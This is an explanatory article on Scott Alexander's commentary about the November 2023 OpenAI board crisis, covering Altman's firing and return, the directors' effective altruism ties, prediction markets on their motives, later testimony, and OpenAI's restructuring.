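# Scott Alexander on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis and AI Safety

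## The firing of Sam Altman and what Alexander wrote about it

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and on 22 November Altman got his job back. Two of the four directors who had voted him out had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its main causes are global health, animal welfare and the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Many commentators blamed the crisis on EA and on the AI safety researchers and campaigners close to it.

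Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, answered them on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, which by his rough estimate had 50,000 readers at the time. He wrote as a supporter of effective altruism. In his post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (the defence essay), he calls effective altruists "we" and ranks protecting and growing the movement as his first hundred priorities. A day later, in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, he mentioned that he had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to give away ten percent of his annual income, and that he probably would not give much without it. He also thinks there is a serious risk that AI will wipe out humanity within the next few decades. That puts him close to the people he calls "safetyists", who think advanced AI could be catastrophic and put preventing that first.

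Alexander's sympathies were not all with the board. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Alexander took the size of the promise as "strong evidence that they really care about alignment", as quoted on Scene Wiki's *Ilya Sutskever* page. He was also grateful to Altman, one of two people quoted in his defence in the New York Times article that exposed his identity. Alexander wrote in his links post for May 2024 that he remained grateful to both, according to the extracts in Scene Wiki's *Altman* page, an index to the blog's archive. His main posts on the crisis from late 2023 do not mention this.

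### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its research turned out to need far more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit arm that could take investment. Microsoft became the largest backer, committing $10 billion in cash and computing credits. By October 2023 the company was valued at $80 billion.

The nonprofit remained at the top of the corporate structure. It owned and controlled a for-profit company that controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. A holding company owned the majority, and employees and other investors held their shares through it. OpenAI called the arrangement "capped-profit." Alexander later wrote, in a passage collected by Scene Wiki, that an investor could earn up to 100 times the original stake and that everything above the cap went to the nonprofit.

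Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can vote them out for ruining the share price. Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors had no such power. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to pursue its mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area) for the benefit of humanity. The bylaws let a majority of them remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The directors could also dismiss the chief executive.

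The board had full legal authority over OpenAI, but investors and staff could walk away, and the company could lose its staff within days. It depended on Microsoft's money and computers and on the work of about 770 employees, many of whom owned shares. In November 2023, a planned share sale would have valued the company at $86 billion.

The board shrank from nine members to six during 2023. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, another investor; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left and were not replaced. The remaining directors were Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority now took four votes instead of five.

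### The five days

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted for removal. They told Altman on a video call at about noon, California time, on Friday 17 November, minutes before the decision took effect. The board's public statement cited a "deliberative review process" and said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which had lost confidence in him, but it gave no example. Columbia Journalism Review noted this omission in its recap and compared the episode to the television satire *Silicon Valley*. An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance", but the directors' reasons remained in dispute for years.

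The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, quit within hours. Investors began pressing for Altman's return almost immediately. By Saturday the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but they missed the deadline for the deal. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

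On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research unit there, and OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Of the 770 employees, 745 eventually signed it. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman on Friday, also signed and publicly apologised for his part. The board had also approached Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, about a possible merger, but he had declined.

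Altman returned on Wednesday 22 November. Under the agreement, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. An interim board of three took over: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only remaining member of the four who had voted to remove Altman.

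Alexander suggested two explanations for this trio in *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), part of his Astral Codex Ten column on prediction markets, where prices show how likely traders think an event is. The three were supposed to choose a full board, and their selection might have been a bargain between factions, in which D'Angelo would pick two directors who cared about AI safety, Taylor two business people, and Summers two neutral tiebreakers. Or Taylor and Summers might simply have been chosen for their reputation as good board members, with D'Angelo kept on for continuity. Forecasters leaned towards the second explanation, and the appointments of March 2024 support it. The new directors were a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board with them, after the law firm WilmerHale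 had concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal".

### The directors' ties to effective altruism

Toner's connection to effective altruism is the easiest to trace. She came across the movement as a student in Melbourne. She went on to work for GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, and for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, where she recommended grants for work on AI policy. In 2019 she joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy had launched with a $55 million grant. In late 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, invited her to take over his seat on OpenAI's board.

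Alexander explains the origin of that seat in a footnote to the defence essay. Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI while it was still purely a nonprofit and got a board seat in return, which "later went to Helen Toner". So the movement gained its place on the board when OpenAI depended on donations, well before ChatGPT and before Microsoft invested billions.

Alexander counts McCauley's seat as the second EA seat but says in the same footnote that he is not sure how she got it. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. This ties her to the movement but does not make her its delegate, as Karnofsky's handover might suggest Toner was.

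D'Angelo is harder to classify. He ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had never described himself as an effective altruist. He had worked at Facebook in its early years with Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and he sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. But Moskovitz's beliefs are weak evidence of D'Angelo's. Alexander wrote that D'Angelo seemed to have sided with the effective altruists in the fight, and that he did not know how to count him. Sutskever, the fourth vote, co-founded OpenAI and helped lead its Superalignment team. He clearly worried about AI safety, but Alexander does not list him as an effective altruist.

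Alexander, half in jest, lists among effective altruism's achievements that it "held majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend". Toner and McCauley were two of the four directors who remained once Altman and Brockman had gone, so the claim is true only if D'Angelo or Sutskever also counts as an effective altruist. Critics who described the firing as an EA operation need the same assumption. Alexander admits in the essay that he is "slightly conflating" effective altruism with the rationalist community (a neighbouring circle of writers and programmers interested in clear reasoning) and with people who fear AI. That does little harm in a list of good works, but it does more when the question is who was responsible for a vote.

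Effective altruism was already in trouble when the board fired Altman. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous adherent and one of its biggest donors. A jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before the firing, so FTX was still in the news when the second scandal began.

### Alexander's texts

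Four pieces from the weeks after the firing bear on the crisis, though only two of them discuss it at any length.

- The defence essay came out in late November 2023, after Altman's return. Alexander lists what effective altruism has achieved and argues that the failures at FTX and OpenAI are small beside it.
- *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* followed the next day. It is a reply to the writer Freddie deBoer, who had called effective altruism "a shell game" because everyone already agrees with its sensible parts. OpenAI does not come up. An audio reading followed on 4 December, in the feed of the SSC Podcast (2023), which carries spoken versions of his posts.
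- *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (the markets post) carries its date in its title. Alexander goes through the prediction markets on the firing and gives his own guess at what the directors were trying to do.
- "Son Of Bride Of Bay Area House Party" is a satirical story from December 2023. It opens three weeks after the firing, with a taxi driver, a policeman and an armed robber all pestering the narrator for theories about it. The audio version appeared on 18 December, according to Play Podcasts' listing of the *Astral Codex Ten Podcast*.

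Alexander wrote the essay to defend a movement under attack. In a sentence or two, he lists the firing as one of two embarrassments, saying that effective altruists sat on a board that dismissed its chief executive and then "backpedaled" when he threatened to wreck the company. He does not discuss whether the directors were right. He takes up that sort of question in the markets post, a column that also covers a dating site and the presidential election in Argentina. His tone there is much more tentative, but that post is the place to start for his view of the firing itself.

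The extracts on Scene Wiki include Alexander's later comments on the resignations from OpenAI's safety team in May 2024, on the company's attempt to loosen the nonprofit's control, on a new book about the firing in April 2025, and on testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in December 2025. His account of the settlement became harsher over time. In December 2023 he called the three interim directors "mutually agreeable". In a later essay he wrote that Altman had fired all the independent directors, with the possible exception of D'Angelo, and "handpicked their replacements". The later description fits the board of March 2024 better than the interim board, whose three members the outgoing directors had also accepted.

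Alexander wrote about all of this as an outsider. He cited newspaper reports, market prices, a book and court documents, and reported no conversation with any of the directors. He admitted gaps in his knowledge. Besides his questions about McCauley's seat and D'Angelo's convictions, he could not understand why the board had done so little to explain itself to the public. More than two weeks after the dismissal, with Altman back at OpenAI, Alexander wrote in the markets post that he was "still curious for the full story".

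## What Alexander thought the board's motives were

Alexander thought the directors fired Altman because they were supposed to oversee him and no longer believed what he told them. Commentators in 2023 tended to conflate this explanation with two others: that OpenAI had made a dangerous technical advance that frightened the directors, and that the directors thought the company was rushing AI products to market and wanted to slow it down. Alexander also guessed what the directors feared Altman would do next.

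The slow-down explanation became popular early. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, the programmer Simon Willison recommended a report in The Atlantic, which he thought strongly supported the theory that the crisis came from a deep disagreement over commercial speed and cautious research. The disagreement was real, but it had lasted for years (Altman wrote to staff about the company's "tribes" in 2019), so it does not explain why four directors acted without warning on one Friday in November.

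### Betting on a "why" question

In his December 2023 markets post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander drew his evidence from a market about why the board fired Altman. The market was on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write, and traders had put about 1.7 million units of the site's currency into it. Alexander used it mainly to show how hard such a question is to write.

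The question of whether Altman would return had two possible answers and an outcome anyone could check, but the board's motives could be worded in any number of ways. The market's creator let users add their own answers, and they entered both "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". This split the bets on one story among several answers, so no single price showed how likely traders thought the story was. The creator also promised to pay out on every answer that turned out to be true. Alexander pointed out that this rewards vagueness, since the safest answer is one that fits almost any account. One user had entered the board's own phrase about Altman not being "consistently candid", and the creator had to disqualify it by fiat.

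Alexander's solution was a short, fixed list of mutually exclusive answers, plus "Other". This can also fail, because if reporters later uncover a reason that nobody listed, all the plausible answers fall under "Other" and the market becomes useless.

Another user had tried a version of this design, with mutually exclusive answers whose payouts had to add up to 100%. Alexander took this to mean that the creator could split the payout among several answers. If the firing was 90% about an attempt to oust a director and 10% about artificial general intelligence (AGI), those answers would pay 90% and 10%. A trader who had bought the first answer at 70% would make a profit, and one who had bought it at 95% would lose money. Traders could therefore bet on a mixture of causes, which was hard to do in the crowded market.

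Traders in the two markets favoured similar explanations. In the crowded market, the five leading answers, apart from "we won't know", were all versions of the claim that the board thought Altman was manipulating its members to get rid of Helen Toner. In the better-designed one, traders with a strong opinion also favoured an attempt to oust a director as the explanation. Alexander called this a firm conclusion, but it was firm only in the sense that traders agreed. They had read the same newspapers as everyone else, and the markets' creators would have to rely on those newspapers to settle the bets.

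### The fight over Toner's seat

The newspaper story began with a paper that Toner co-wrote in October 2023. It compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic, which had delayed releasing its chatbot, and seemed to criticise OpenAI for "stoking the flames of AI hype". Altman confronted her. She defended the paper but later apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people might read it.

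Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing Toner, according to a New Yorker report that a commenter excerpted under *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend*. When the directors compared notes, some felt that he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's side told the magazine that he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone. On 9 December, after Alexander's post, the New York Times reported that Altman had wrongly claimed that Tasha McCauley wanted Toner removed.

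One seat mattered this much because the board had only six directors. Altman needed four votes to remove Toner. He had his own and Greg Brockman's and probably counted on Ilya Sutskever's, so he was one short. A false report of McCauley's opinion could have helped him win over Adam D'Angelo. With Toner gone, three votes out of five would be a majority. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Willison reprinted, argued that Altman could then have appointed one friendly director after another and kept control of the board permanently.

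Another commenter objected that the directors faced no emergency. If Sutskever was secretly on Toner's side, Altman would have lost any vote by four to two, and the majority could have kept her on the board. But Sutskever's support for Toner was less firm than this argument assumes. Elon Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had "at least at one point" expressed support for it. He thought her paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. Altman's complaint about Toner was therefore more than a pretext, since one of the people who later voted to fire Altman shared it. But the testimony also makes the threat to her seat more credible.

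### Safety without an unsafe product

Alexander wrote little about the technical explanation. Reuters had reported that a breakthrough called Q*, a model that had learned to do mathematics, led to the firing. Traders thought Q* existed but was not a breakthrough and had nothing to do with the firing. Alexander reported their view without disagreeing.

Alexander gave his own view of the board's aim later in the same Astral Codex Ten post, while discussing whether the firing had made AI more or less dangerous. He suggested that without the firing, Altman would have seized control of the board and removed the nonprofit element, and OpenAI would have become an "unconstrained, full-speed-ahead for-profit company". He wrote that preventing this was "probably what the board thought they were doing".

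A director could act on that motive while believing that every OpenAI product of 2023 was harmless, because safetyists worry most about systems that do not exist yet. When a company builds one, somebody has to be able to delay or cancel it, even if investors stand to lose billions. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board had that power. If the chief executive chose the directors, or if they could not trust what he told them, they would still have the formal power but be unable to use it in practice. They might also discover this too late, because he could pack the board long before any dangerous product was ready.

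The same facts could also be explained without any concern for safety. Directors of a furniture company would also object if the chief executive misled them and tried to remove one of them. The board's distrust of Altman therefore doesn't prove that it acted for the sake of safety, which depends on what the directors wanted to use their authority for.

After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Toner's reply is weak evidence of why she had voted to fire Altman days earlier, because she made it during a fight, but someone concerned only with good management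 would be unlikely to say it.

### The review and the directors' own accounts

The law firm WilmerHale began its review of the firing on 8 December 2023, four days after Alexander's post. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The lawyers also concluded that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons.

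These findings are strong evidence against the Q* story and the slow-down theory. They fit Alexander's preferred explanation, distrust, but they support his guess about the board's larger aim less. According to the summary, the directors thought that firing Altman would ease "internal management challenges". The summary doesn't mention a struggle for control of the board or of the nonprofit's future.

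The summary has limits as evidence. OpenAI released it in the same announcement that returned Altman to the board and expressed full confidence in him. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that no written report of the investigation had come out. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review, but he could not judge the integrity of the investigation.

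Toner gave her fullest public account up to then in a May 2024 podcast interview, where she said Altman had withheld information from the board, including the plan to release ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had started as a research project built on a model already available for eight months, and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. Toner also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. This charge matters most for Alexander's reading because it makes candour a safety issue, since directors who are misinformed about safety checks cannot tell whether a product has passed them.

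Taylor and Summers replied to Toner and McCauley in The Economist that month. As quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, they said the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement". The directors could still have had a safety reason for wanting him gone, even if it didn't make replacing him necessary.

The jury in Musk's case heard both women's testimony in May 2026. Toner said there had been "no one single cause". Fortune (2026) quoted her as describing a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" that included lies and resistance to oversight, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). McCauley had joined the board believing that OpenAI's structure could withstand pressure from investors, but the structure depended on the company's leaders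 keeping the directors informed. Their testimony is close to the first half of Alexander's guess, that the board was defending its ability to govern. Alexander inferred the second half, that Altman would have removed the nonprofit, and gave no source for it.

Altman also testified. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He attributed part of the conflict to "misunderstandings".

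### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever, who had no formal tie to effective altruism, made the most detailed case against Altman in a 52-page memo that the independent directors had requested. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of turning them against each other. He told Musk's lawyer that he had considered "Termination" the appropriate action. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, using a form of disappearing email, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make their discussions "disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

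Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, since before Toner's paper. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which became true after the departures of 2023. The quarrel over Toner, which Manifold's traders preferred as an explanation, helps explain why the directors acted in November, but at least one of them had already made up his mind for other reasons.

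The memo was better evidence of distrust than of the claims it made. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One passage, about Altman's departure from the startup incubator Y Combinator, relied on what Murati said another executive had told her, and Sutskever never checked with that executive. Another concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever admitted under questioning that he had not known whether it did, or whether Altman was for or against it. He said he had not spoken to several of the people he named because "it didn't occur to me", and that the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

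Sutskever did not withdraw the accusation. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, which gave him some reason to go easy on Altman. Murati's testimony also supports part of the memo. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But Sutskever had relied heavily on her, so her testimony confirms where his evidence came from but does little to corroborate it independently.

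### The talks with Anthropic

Alexander's markets post also discussed a rumour that the board had tried to merge OpenAI with a competitor. He could see the appeal of a merger, since safetyists generally want fewer leading laboratories because competition pushes each of them to hurry. He wrote that if he had been in charge of OpenAI and all his employees were about to leave, he might have tried to get some improvement in safety out of the situation. He also noted that OpenAI had promised in its charter to join forces with other laboratories when superintelligence was near. But traders seemed to think the board had not tried a merger, and he did not pursue the idea further.

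The rumour had more basis than the traders thought. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, probably on the Saturday, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. They held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended "extremely" quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but he did not know whether she or Anthropic had contacted the other first.

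Toner disputes this. In a statement quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, she wrote, "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen," and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. Neither side denies that the call took place. How wrong the traders were depends on whether one brief conversation counts as an attempt.

OpenAI's lawyer hinted in the deposition at a less flattering motive. She asked about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and his marriage to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection and offered nothing to suggest that she had voted on Anthropic's behalf. The talks also began after the board had dismissed Altman, when it urgently needed someone to run the company. They may show what some directors would consider in a crisis, but they are poor evidence of why the board dismissed him.

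### Alexander's later comments

Alexander kept returning to the subject as evidence came out, usually in a paragraph of a links post. In early 2024 he wrote that the board had accused a "hotshot CEO" of deception without a "smoking gun". In the same passage, reposted as *Against Learning From Dramatic Events by Scott Alexander*, he suggested a possible influence on the board. After FTX collapsed, people had told effective altruists to call out this kind of behaviour quickly, and he thought they had taken the lesson too much to heart. He gave no evidence that Toner or McCauley had FTX in mind.

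After Toner's interview, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Links for May 2024* (2024) that "the story is still the same", and he found the new details "individually weak". Toner said the board had acted in secret because Altman would do everything in his power to undermine it as soon as he suspected anything. Alexander thought most people had already assumed this. He was still confused about why the directors had not at least consulted a few people they trusted.

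His wording was not always consistent. In one later passage collected by Scene Wiki, he states flatly that Altman's attempt to fire independent directors caused the "coup". In another, he writes that a faction of idealists "got cold feet" and fired Altman, which sounds more like the slow-down theory he had passed over in 2023. Neither passage takes account of the executives' complaints, which newspapers reported in December 2023.

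By April 2025, Alexander again thought the board had fired Altman because it distrusted him. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Links for April 2025* (2025) that a new book had revealed most of the story, and that the real reason for the firing was that Altman "wasn't consistently candid. Not sure what I expected." This was the reason the board had originally given, which Manifold had rejected as a non-explanation. He also suggested that the directors had relied too much on Murati while she was "playing both sides off against each other".

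Sutskever's deposition led to Alexander's largest revision. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For December 2025* (2025), Alexander wrote that Murati and Sutskever may have led the effort and won over the rest of the board. That would mean the effort did not start with the two directors who had ties to effective altruism. Sutskever's testimony partly supports this. He told the court in May 2026 that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", as quoted in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But he had also testified that the independent directors asked him for the memo, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo. By his account, they were already looking for evidence before he sent them any.

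## Whether the firing helped or harmed AI safety

One of the prediction markets in Alexander's December 2023 Astral Codex Ten column was about whether the firing had made AI more or less dangerous. Its creator promised to judge the whole chain of events that began with the board's decision, so Altman's return did not cancel the bets. Alexander said he wasn't sure how to think about the question and sketched a case for each answer.

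Alexander called the pessimistic case "very strong" because everything was back where it had started, except that AI companies were now "radicalized against EAs and safetyists". He rated the optimistic case "weaker". It rests on his guess that Altman would otherwise have taken over the board and removed the nonprofit. Instead, Altman lost his own seat, and the new board was going to include "some safetyists or at least socially-minded nonprofit people".

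The pessimistic and optimistic cases use different baselines. The pessimistic case compares December 2023 with the morning of 17 November, before the board acted. The optimistic case compares it with how December 2023 would have looked if Altman had won the fight over Helen Toner's seat. Alexander thought the market's creator might choose the second comparison and decide that risk had fallen. That comparison is the better way to measure an effect, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the board had done nothing. The answer depends on how likely Altman was to take over. If he had one chance in five, the firing prevented on average only a fifth of the harm that the optimistic case assumes, but it caused the backlash whether or not he would have succeeded.

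The outcome was also worse than "back to square one," since both directors with ties to effective altruism had lost their board seats, as had Ilya Sutskever.

Alexander concluded that the board had achieved its goal but that "the big PR defeat outshone the ambiguous business victory". The directors' silence puzzled him and left everyone else to guess. His house-party story opens by joking about this guessing, with a taxi driver who wants to know what Sutskever saw and people in the street who ask what Altman hadn't been candid about.

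### The compromise board

Whether the outcome was a "business victory" depended on who would sit on OpenAI's permanent board. Alexander's theory that the three interim directors were a bargain between factions works only if Adam D'Angelo was a safetyist, which was the part Alexander was least sure of. D'Angelo knew the arguments about AI risk well, but he could also be seen as the most moderate member of the old board.

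Alexander looked for clues in a prediction market on who would be a director on 1 January 2024. Most traders didn't expect a full board by then, so he relied on the few who did. The only prominent safety advocate among their candidates was Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, and Alexander doubted that OpenAI was considering him. He bet on Fei-Fei Li, whom he described as an AI ethics person who attacked alignment researchers even though they were her natural allies.

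Neither Shear nor Li was among the directors OpenAI appointed in March 2024. One new director, a former head of the Gates Foundation, fits Alexander's category of "socially-minded nonprofit people", but none came from the AI safety movement.

### Why the companies' goodwill mattered

In August 2022, more than a year before the crisis, Alexander had explained what safetyists stood to lose. His essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" opens with a section called *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, in which he imagines a world where oil companies and environmentalists go to the same parties and think of themselves as one profession. He wrote that AI was like this. Two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies building more capable systems, and people worried about AI had helped found both.

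Readers often asked Alexander why AI safety advocates didn't fight the companies instead. He answered that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies most responsive to shame, and give the lead to others that cared less. He asked whether, hypothetically, readers would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He admitted the answer might change if the delay were thirty years instead of four.

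He also thought the alliance brought practical benefits. The companies paid for safety research and gave the researchers access to their newest models. Most AI researchers outside the safety field were neutral or friendly towards it, but they would be harder to recruit if they came to see safetyists the way "Texas oilmen think of environmentalists". Companies on good terms with safetyists might also accept temporary measures, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results, or help to draft regulation. Alexander called the case for betraying the companies "pretty slim".

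The firing looked like a betrayal to many people in the industry. The directors had a legal right to dismiss Altman and no duty to ally with the companies, but employees who saw their jobs and shares at risk had little reason to care.

Some safetyists valued the alliance less. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, discussed Alexander's argument in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought her colleagues were wrong to show so little interest in slowing AI down. Anyone who agrees with her will see losing the companies' goodwill as less harmful, since a serious attempt to slow them down would have lost it anyway.

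### Companies, press and public

Some of the hostility to effective altruism at OpenAI predated the firing. According to a Wall Street Journal report that a commenter summarised under *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend*, Sutskever saw executives write in a Slack channel about two days earlier that effective altruism was the real problem and that OpenAI had to cut its ties to the movement. The newspaper wrote that effective altruism had loomed over board and company politics in recent months, particularly after Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction. The firing did, however, give critics a much better example than a paper by Toner.

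Effective altruists were divided during the crisis. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, one user said that Twitter was "full of people laying into EA" but was glad the board had acted, if it had done so for safety. Another called this "incredibly short-sighted" because Altman had the connections to start a rival company or force the board out. The second user soon turned out to be right about Altman's power.

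Alexander began his Astral Codex Ten essay defending effective altruism by listing the abuse its supporters were getting online. Silicon Valley thought they were authoritarian communists, while socialists thought they were hypercapitalists. Opponents of AI thought they were publicists for the industry, while its supporters thought they wanted to ban all AI research. Important people dismissed them as naive children who couldn't cope with their first contact with politics, and journalists suspected them of a conspiracy that had "taken over Washington". These critics agreed only that the movement had endorsed Sam Bankman-Fried and bungled a coup at OpenAI.

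The list is funny and shows that many of the critics had not looked closely, but it doesn't refute any of them. Even when two accusations contradict each other, one of them may be true, and the charge of naivety deserves a serious answer.

The news site Semafor made that charge shortly after the firing, writing that the crisis had revealed the movement's "strange detachment from practical expertise" and that its followers were better on message boards than in boardrooms. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the next day in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*. Semafor had claimed that three of the six directors, including D'Angelo, had "deep ties" to effective altruism. Lovely found 87 mentions of Toner on the Effective Altruism Forum, 24 of Tasha McCauley and none of D'Angelo. He also pointed out that D'Angelo and Sutskever, two of the four directors who fired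 Altman, were senior executives of multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. For Semafor to be right, the two effective altruists would have had to make these executives incompetent.

Lovely did not defend the firing itself. He thought the board had botched it, and that effective altruists should respect experience more and rely less on heroic individuals. He also rejected OpenAI's claim, made before the crisis, that none of its directors were effective altruists.

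Later evidence supports part of Semafor's criticism. In the December 2025 links post reproduced on Scene Wiki, Alexander noted that Sutskever had called the board inexperienced and the firing "rushed", and that those behind it had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. They were badly wrong, as nearly all the employees threatened to leave. But Sutskever made the same mistake after working with those employees for years, so it was hardly unique to effective altruists. Alexander added that Mira Murati changed sides once the firing proved unpopular and let the directors take most of the blame. In *OpenAI*, a post about the testimony, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the opinion that effective altruism had played "a minor role" and had somehow become the scapegoat.

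In his essay defending the movement, Alexander listed among its achievements that it had "won the PR war", citing a recent poll in which 70% of American voters thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority". Days later he wrote of a "big PR defeat". These claims can both be true if the victory was among voters and the defeat was among technology companies and the press.

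Still, the poll is weak evidence of a victory. Voters could agree with the cause without having heard of effective altruism or OpenAI's board, and they could call it a priority without ranking it above rent or health care. The movement also wasn't alone in making the case. Altman had signed a public letter about AI risk in May 2023, along with hundreds of researchers and other prominent figures. A single poll also cannot show whether the firing changed anyone's mind. At most, it suggests that some people outside the industry were still receptive to the safetyists' concerns when the safetyists lost their place at OpenAI.

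### What became of the nonprofit

Altman's attempt to change OpenAI's structure was the hardest test of the optimistic case. Alexander explained the plan in *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* in March 2025, with help from someone who had studied it closely but was not an insider. Altman would set up a new company, which Alexander named "Altman Skulduggery, Inc." to avoid confusion. The new company would buy OpenAI's business from the nonprofit with its own shares.

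Alexander at first saw this as a perpetual motion machine, since the new company would own nothing until the deal went through. He came to accept the logic through an example in which OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit's control but would be worth $100 billion without it. The new company offers the nonprofit 40% of its shares. After the sale those shares are worth $40 billion, so the nonprofit has gained $10 billion, and the other shareholders own the remaining $60 billion.

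The gain comes from removing the nonprofit's control, which the directors of 2023 had wanted to keep. Alexander thought the firing had shown investors how dangerous that control could be to them. Altman had since replaced most of the "idealists" with Silicon Valley business people, but the new directors still had a legal duty to put humanity above shareholders, and even that "fig leaf" made investors nervous. In one funding round, investors made their money conditional on a new structure. If Alexander's account is right, the firing gave investors a stronger reason to demand the change that, in his optimistic case, he credits the board with preventing.

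Alexander called the new directors "hand-picked Altman loyalists" who would approve whatever Altman asked, but charity law protected the nonprofit. Its directors could not legally sell its assets for less than they were worth, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene if they tried. The $40 billion that Altman had floated looked low, since the funding round had valued OpenAI at $157 billion on condition that it left the nonprofit's control. It looked lower still after Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion. Another argument was that the nonprofit should not sell at any price, because its purpose was to build AI for everyone's benefit, and selling its AI company and giving the money to hospitals would hardly achieve that.

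The two attorneys general blocked the plan to sideline the nonprofit's board, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced a different arrangement, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit continued as the OpenAI Foundation and held shares in the new corporation.

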